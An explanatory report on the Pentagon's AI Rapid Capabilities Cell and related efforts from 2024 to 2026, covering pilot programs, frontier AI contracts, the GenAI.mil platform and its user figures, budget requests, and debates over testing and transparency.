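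A council meant to coordinate this work across the department also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that included most of the cell's first eight months. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit. Staff from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing.

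The department had other testers besides the three people at CDAO. CDAO sets policy, and the armed services and defense agencies carry out much of the work with their own staff. GAO looked at only ten parts of the department and one use of AI in each, so its examples may not be typical, but some bear directly on the cell's plan. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where many of the warfighting pilots' users would presumably work. The Air Force complained that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' models.

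In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office, which was supposed to help CDAO follow new testing methods. The order called for reducing its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ending contractor support within a week, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Hegseth's memo forecast savings of $300 million a year. Staffing later partly recovered.

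By July 2025 the Defense Department had finished trials in which people deliberately tried to expose flaws and biases in language models for health care. The trials found more than 800 potential issues, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests 1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions*. It is unclear whether the cell was involved. An error rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts, but developers can use a list of such issues to see what to fix.

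### The $4.2 billion request

Task Force Lima had found that even advanced pilots were short of computing power. The cell's prototypes were supposed to help work out how much the department needed. Elliott told SIGNAL Media in mid-2025 that they would also inform decisions about where to buy computing power and how to pay for it. HigherGov's *Alpha 1 Development Activities* shows that the 2026 budget request still included some work of this kind, in a "Frontier AI" initiative to speed up adoption of commercial models through rapid prototyping.

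For fiscal year 2027, the department requested $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. That is 210 times the $20 million for computing power and sandboxes, and 42 times the cell's whole plan. The budget line had received nothing in the two previous years. All of the money depended on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a type of budget law separate from the usual annual spending bills. The budget document did not break the sum down or name the office that would spend it.

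Cameron Stanley, who by then headed CDAO, gave Congress a fuller idea of what the department wanted to build. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, described an "AI Arsenal" with three tiers:

- national centers of 100 megawatts or more, for training the largest models on classified data;
- regional centers of 10 megawatts or more, for adapting models to the needs of particular commands, such as recognizing local dialects in intercepted messages;
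- portable units of up to 1 megawatt, for analyzing drone footage and other data near the fighting, even without a network connection.

One hundred megawatts is about the average electricity use of 80,000 American homes. The $4.2 billion may well be for the same program, since Stanley called the national centers part of "our sovereign infrastructure", but the statement doesn't mention the request.

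The original $20 million is only partly comparable, because it was for places to test generative AI on commercial clouds. The new centers would also process video, sensor data and intercepted signals, and the department would have to pay for buildings and power supplies as well as chips. Stanley wanted the centers mostly for strategic reasons. China had invested heavily in computing and energy, and Iranian drones and missiles had struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 war. Neither the statement nor Defence Blog's account of the budget links the size of the project to anything the cell's pilots had found.

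The plan for national centers also reflected a change of mind. Lugo had seen no point in competing with companies that already built frontier models, but Stanley wanted the centers to train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models". Stanley still told Congress that the department should use commercial innovation instead of competing with it. These aims are compatible if companies train the models for the department, on secret data that they could not otherwise use. Stanley said that new infrastructure could take three to five years, so in the meantime the department would work with industry to use existing computing capacity.

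## What was done from 2025 to late 2026

### The four pilots

Plumb promised in December 2024 that the cell's four pilots would start "immediately". In an undated interview about half a year later, roughly June or July 2025, Elliott told SIGNAL Media that teams would begin building prototypes that month and that the cell's leaders wanted to deliver them within the year. Elliott said the prototypes would be part of a contract, so the cell may have been arranging one during the first half of the year.

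Elliott also said the cell would work with users to learn whether each tool had improved or worsened their performance, but he gave no results. He didn't name any pilots, host commands or users in that interview or in the June 2025 conference remarks that MeriTalk reported. CDAO's web page for the cell, still online in July 2026, didn't list any either.

*Army Leaders Embrace AI for Command Decisions as Pentagon Accelerates Technology Race*, an October 2025 article on Military.com, describes the four pilots as already running and their early results as promising. But the budget and 90-day format it reports come from Plumb's announcement ten months earlier. The only specific result it reports comes from a test of chatbots that helped military doctors write clinical notes. This test was probably part of the health care trials that found more than 800 potential issues.

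The article is poor evidence that the pilots were running. It dates the test to January 2025, so the test is unlikely to have been a pilot. A 90-day pilot that began on the day of the cell's launch would have ended on 11 March, and Elliott said months later that prototype work was only starting. The article also mentions simulated Pacific battles in which AI greatly reduced the time commanders needed, but it gives no figures or source.

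Thunderforge, a project run by the cell's partner DIU, applies AI to operational planning and falls under one of the cell's fifteen headings. But CDAO's page for the cell doesn't mention it, and without a source that connects the two, it makes more sense to count Thunderforge as a separate project.

### The Ask Sage extension

In June 2025 CDAO paid to give the combatant commands an Army generative AI tool, the Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace. The Army had launched the workspace in May under a five-year, $49 million contract with the company Ask Sage. CDAO's one-year, $10 million contract opened it to new users in the commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion*.

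The workspace runs models from several companies and uses them to check one another's answers. This can catch a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that they all make. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the workspace had gained about 19,000 users in less than 45 days. The 30-day free trial may have attracted some of them.

By mid-July CDAO was describing the extension as a service it already provided, so the department had both bought and deployed it. Neither CDAO nor Breaking Defense mentioned the cell in connection with the extension. The cell may still have been involved, since Elliott told SIGNAL Media that it should provide general-use tools as well as prototypes.

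### Four agreements worth up to $200 million each

On 16 June 2025 the department announced an agreement with OpenAI for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". In July, CDAO (2025) announced similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The government could spend up to $200 million under each of the four awards. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it legally committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start, about 1% of the maximum.

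The often-quoted total of $800 million assumes that CDAO exercised every option on all four agreements, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. In August, a defense official would not say directly whether CDAO had placed any orders, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. OpenAI named three possible uses: improving how troops and their families get health care, examining data on programs and purchases, and cyber defense. All three resemble areas on the cell's list. But DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said that the applications were "yet to be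 determined" and that the company's policies prohibited using its models to develop weapons.

The cell may have run these agreements, and they may be the four missing pilots, but the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI called its own agreement a pilot program, and the award came at about the time when Elliott said that prototype work was starting under a contract. However, Plumb had divided the pilots by subject, two military and two administrative, while CDAO gave all four companies the same broad task. CDAO's July announcement does not mention the cell, and DefenseScoop brought up the cell's fifteen areas only as background to the OpenAI deal.

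The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes further details that came out after a lawsuit for the contract records. According to an extract on the AI Now Institute's website, the contracts scheduled the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments. The companies probably know more than anyone else about their next models, which is a reason to ask for their forecasts but not to rely on them alone.

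The department also planned to continue this sort of work through the "Frontier AI" initiative in its 2026 budget request. According to HigherGov's summary, which doesn't name the cell, the initiative would pair AI companies with combatant commands, help the department buy models in bulk and develop criteria for taking on new pilots. The initiative is only part of a budget line that rose from $53.3 million in 2025 to a requested $582.6 million. The line also covers data labeling, simulation and cloud systems shared with allies.

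### GenAI.mil

The cell's best-documented achievement is GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's staff access to commercial models. When it opened on 9 December 2025, the War Department (2025) said the cell had driven the launch. Lane reports in *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation* that Maj. Gage Egierski, who manages an Air Force AI program, also credited CDAO and the cell with leading the work. GenAI.mil is not one of the four pilots Plumb described. It was for about three million people at once, while a pilot was supposed to try a tool with a limited group.

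At launch the only model was a government version of Google's Gemini. Users could chat with it and set up agents. It could also search for relevant material before writing an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The department said that this technique and a connection to Google Search "dramatically" reduced the risk of hallucination, but did not say by how much. The site reminded users to double-check everything.

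GenAI.mil's security approval, Impact Level 5, covered sensitive but unclassified information, which ruled out much of the warfighting half of the cell's list. A logistics officer could use the platform to rewrite a shipping guide, for example, but not to summarize secret reports on fuel in a war zone. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, still presented the platform as serving organizational, intelligence and warfighting work. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) noted that there were few details of how this would work.

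The department was slower to add other companies' models. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (February 2026) announced that ChatGPT would join the platform. It went live on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Grok was added the same day. Both had the same Impact Level 5 approval as Gemini. The department expected staff to use ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

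Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to join the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that these actions were illegal. The department still did not add Claude when it added Grok and ChatGPT.

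### User counts and better work

Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users. At the start of July, Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. In September, James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the platform. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* that about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day.

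Other figures are hard to reconcile with these. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users in June, three times Mazol's later estimate of near-daily users. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a weekly figure higher than the total Mazol had stated two days before. Mazol may have been repeating July's total. The baseline of 80,000 is also uncertain. Constantin applied it to the platform's launch, but Mazol applied it to everyone in the department who was using generative AI when the Trump administration took office, almost eleven months before the launch.

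Whichever count is right, the platform is clearly popular, and people who return to it every day probably find it useful. But user counts don't measure the quality or speed of their work. Suppose an officer used to spend two hours writing a weekly report and now spends twenty minutes generating it and two hours correcting it. The officer would count as a power user despite losing twenty minutes a week. Skipping the corrections would save time, but someone else might have to deal with the errors.

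The department could have tested whether the platform helped by opening it to randomly chosen units first and comparing their work with that of units still waiting. It gave everyone access in the same week, which made this comparison impossible for the original launch. The department could still compare units on classified networks if it introduces the service there in stages.

The number of agents has the same limitation. Stanley reported more than 60,000 in May, although another official had said in April that staff had created 100,000. Many of those may never have been used. Stanley's examples included agents that search federal law or give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Lawyers could score these agents' answers fairly easily, but Stanley gave no accuracy figures. He said more than 30,000 people had received training, about one for every forty users at the time.

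Collins's *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (2026) reports that CDAO also created a GenAI.mil Task Force to help units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, use the platform. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* found that reviews of GenAI.mil were mixed. Some critics thought the launch was hasty, and others questioned whether the platform was better than NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and Ask Sage.

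### The seven projects of 2026

In January 2026 the department published an AI strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil. Mapes, Stanley's deputy, outlined them in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), and Stanley described most of them to Congress. The right-hand column below is only a comparison of subjects.

| Project | Purpose | Closest areas on the 2024 list |
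|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Develop semi-autonomous drone swarms | Uncrewed and autonomous systems |
| Agent Network | Put AI agents into command systems | Command and control |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulate battles to test tactics and human-machine teams | Operational planning; weapons development and testing |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence into military capabilities faster | Intelligence; weapons development and testing |
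| Project GRANT | Make deterrence more responsive | Unclear, perhaps operational planning |
| GenAI.mil | Give all staff commercial models | Mostly the enterprise areas |
| Enterprise Agents | Build agents for office processes | Any of the enterprise areas |

The overlap is considerable, but any list of military AI projects would overlap with fifteen such broad headings. Stanley said that the projects drew on Project Maven, a 2017 effort to find objects in drone video, in which engineers worked alongside intelligence analysts. He didn't mention the cell or its pilots in his statement.

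The most impressive results in that statement also come from Maven. Stanley said the Maven Smart System, the command software that grew out of the project, had helped cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours during the 2026 war with Iran. That claim concerns the work itself, but it is an official's summary and gives no error rate. Because it covers a whole system of data feeds and image recognition, it can't show what generative AI contributed.

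Work also took place in some areas that had no project of their own. CDAO helped pay for an AI supply-planning tool at Indo-Pacific Command. During the war, technical experts working beside Transportation Command's staff prototyped dozens of applications (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Both efforts resemble what the cell had promised in logistics, but neither has a documented link to the cell.

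Hegseth gave CDAO 30 days to define measures of "deployment velocity" for the projects and asked for reports at least monthly after that, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Such measures would help identify projects delayed by paperwork, but they would also rate a bad tool that reached users quickly above a good one that took longer to test.

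### Agreements for classified networks

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to bring commercial AI onto networks for secret and more highly restricted information. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The department left out Anthropic, which had been the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Military users were slow to give up Anthropic's tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*.

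No source links these agreements to the cell, but they could matter more to its warfighting areas than GenAI.mil does, since intelligence analysts and war planners need classified data. The department did not explain how it would use the models or when they would become available. In September, Mazol still described putting frontier models on the secret and top secret networks as something the department was "going to" do. Some of the eight companies' models may have been running there by then, but the remark suggests that wide access was still to come.

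### Speed and disclosure

DefenseScoop reported that many senior and technical staff left CDAO in 2025 and that the office lost its technology directorate. On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary of defense, to whom CDAO had reported directly, placed it under the research and engineering office. CDAO (2025) said the move would accelerate the department's use of AI. A critic quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* thought it signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority".

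Mapes argued that the move had made AI more prominent, and that CDAO could concentrate on delivering tools because it no longer needed its own business office. Events partly support this. GenAI.mil opened less than four months later, which showed that the department was still interested in AI. Stanley said that CDAO had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days, but he dated that improvement from July 2025, before the move, so the reorganization can't fully explain it. Some things were also still slow, as ChatGPT's wait of more than six months shows.

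Critics complained that the department was explaining less about its work as it moved faster. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, told DefenseScoop in August 2025 that he used to discuss testing publicly without revealing anything sensitive. He was disappointed that officials would speak only of "risk management practices" when asked how they had vetted the four companies' models. Officials said the department would assess risks during the prototyping. Shanahan agreed that this was a reasonable plan for experiments, but he wanted evidence of safety before anyone used the models in operations.

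The dispute grew after CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. An earlier version of CDAO's leadership page named at least seven people, including the directors of Maven and the department's main data platform. By late November the new site listed only Stanley and Mapes, Vincent reported, and spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said openness about leaders builds trust during a transition.

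The reasons for keeping some test results secret hardly apply to job titles that the office had published a few months earlier. Congress may know more than the public, since Stanley offered to brief members on each of the seven projects. But companies that want to sell to the office and troops who use its tools also need to know who is responsible for them.

### The cell after GenAI.mil

The cell outlasted its original budget plan by at least a few months. In March 2026 Elliott was due to speak at an industry event as the cell's director, no longer its "acting" director, according to GovConWire's *How DOW’s AI Rapid Capabilities Cell Is Accelerating GenAI for Military Missions* (2026). The notice still described the cell's work in the present tense, though its details about funding and uses dated from 2025. The web page still online in July is weaker evidence that the cell was operating,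 because offices often leave old pages up.

Stanley said in the November announcement that the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", Newsroom America reported. Building such prototypes was much of the cell's job, so the remark could mean that its work had ended or that other teams had absorbed it. But existing programs were to continue uninterrupted, according to the same announcement, and the department has not announced the cell's closure. The cell was probably operating in March 2026, but its status at the end of the year is unclear.
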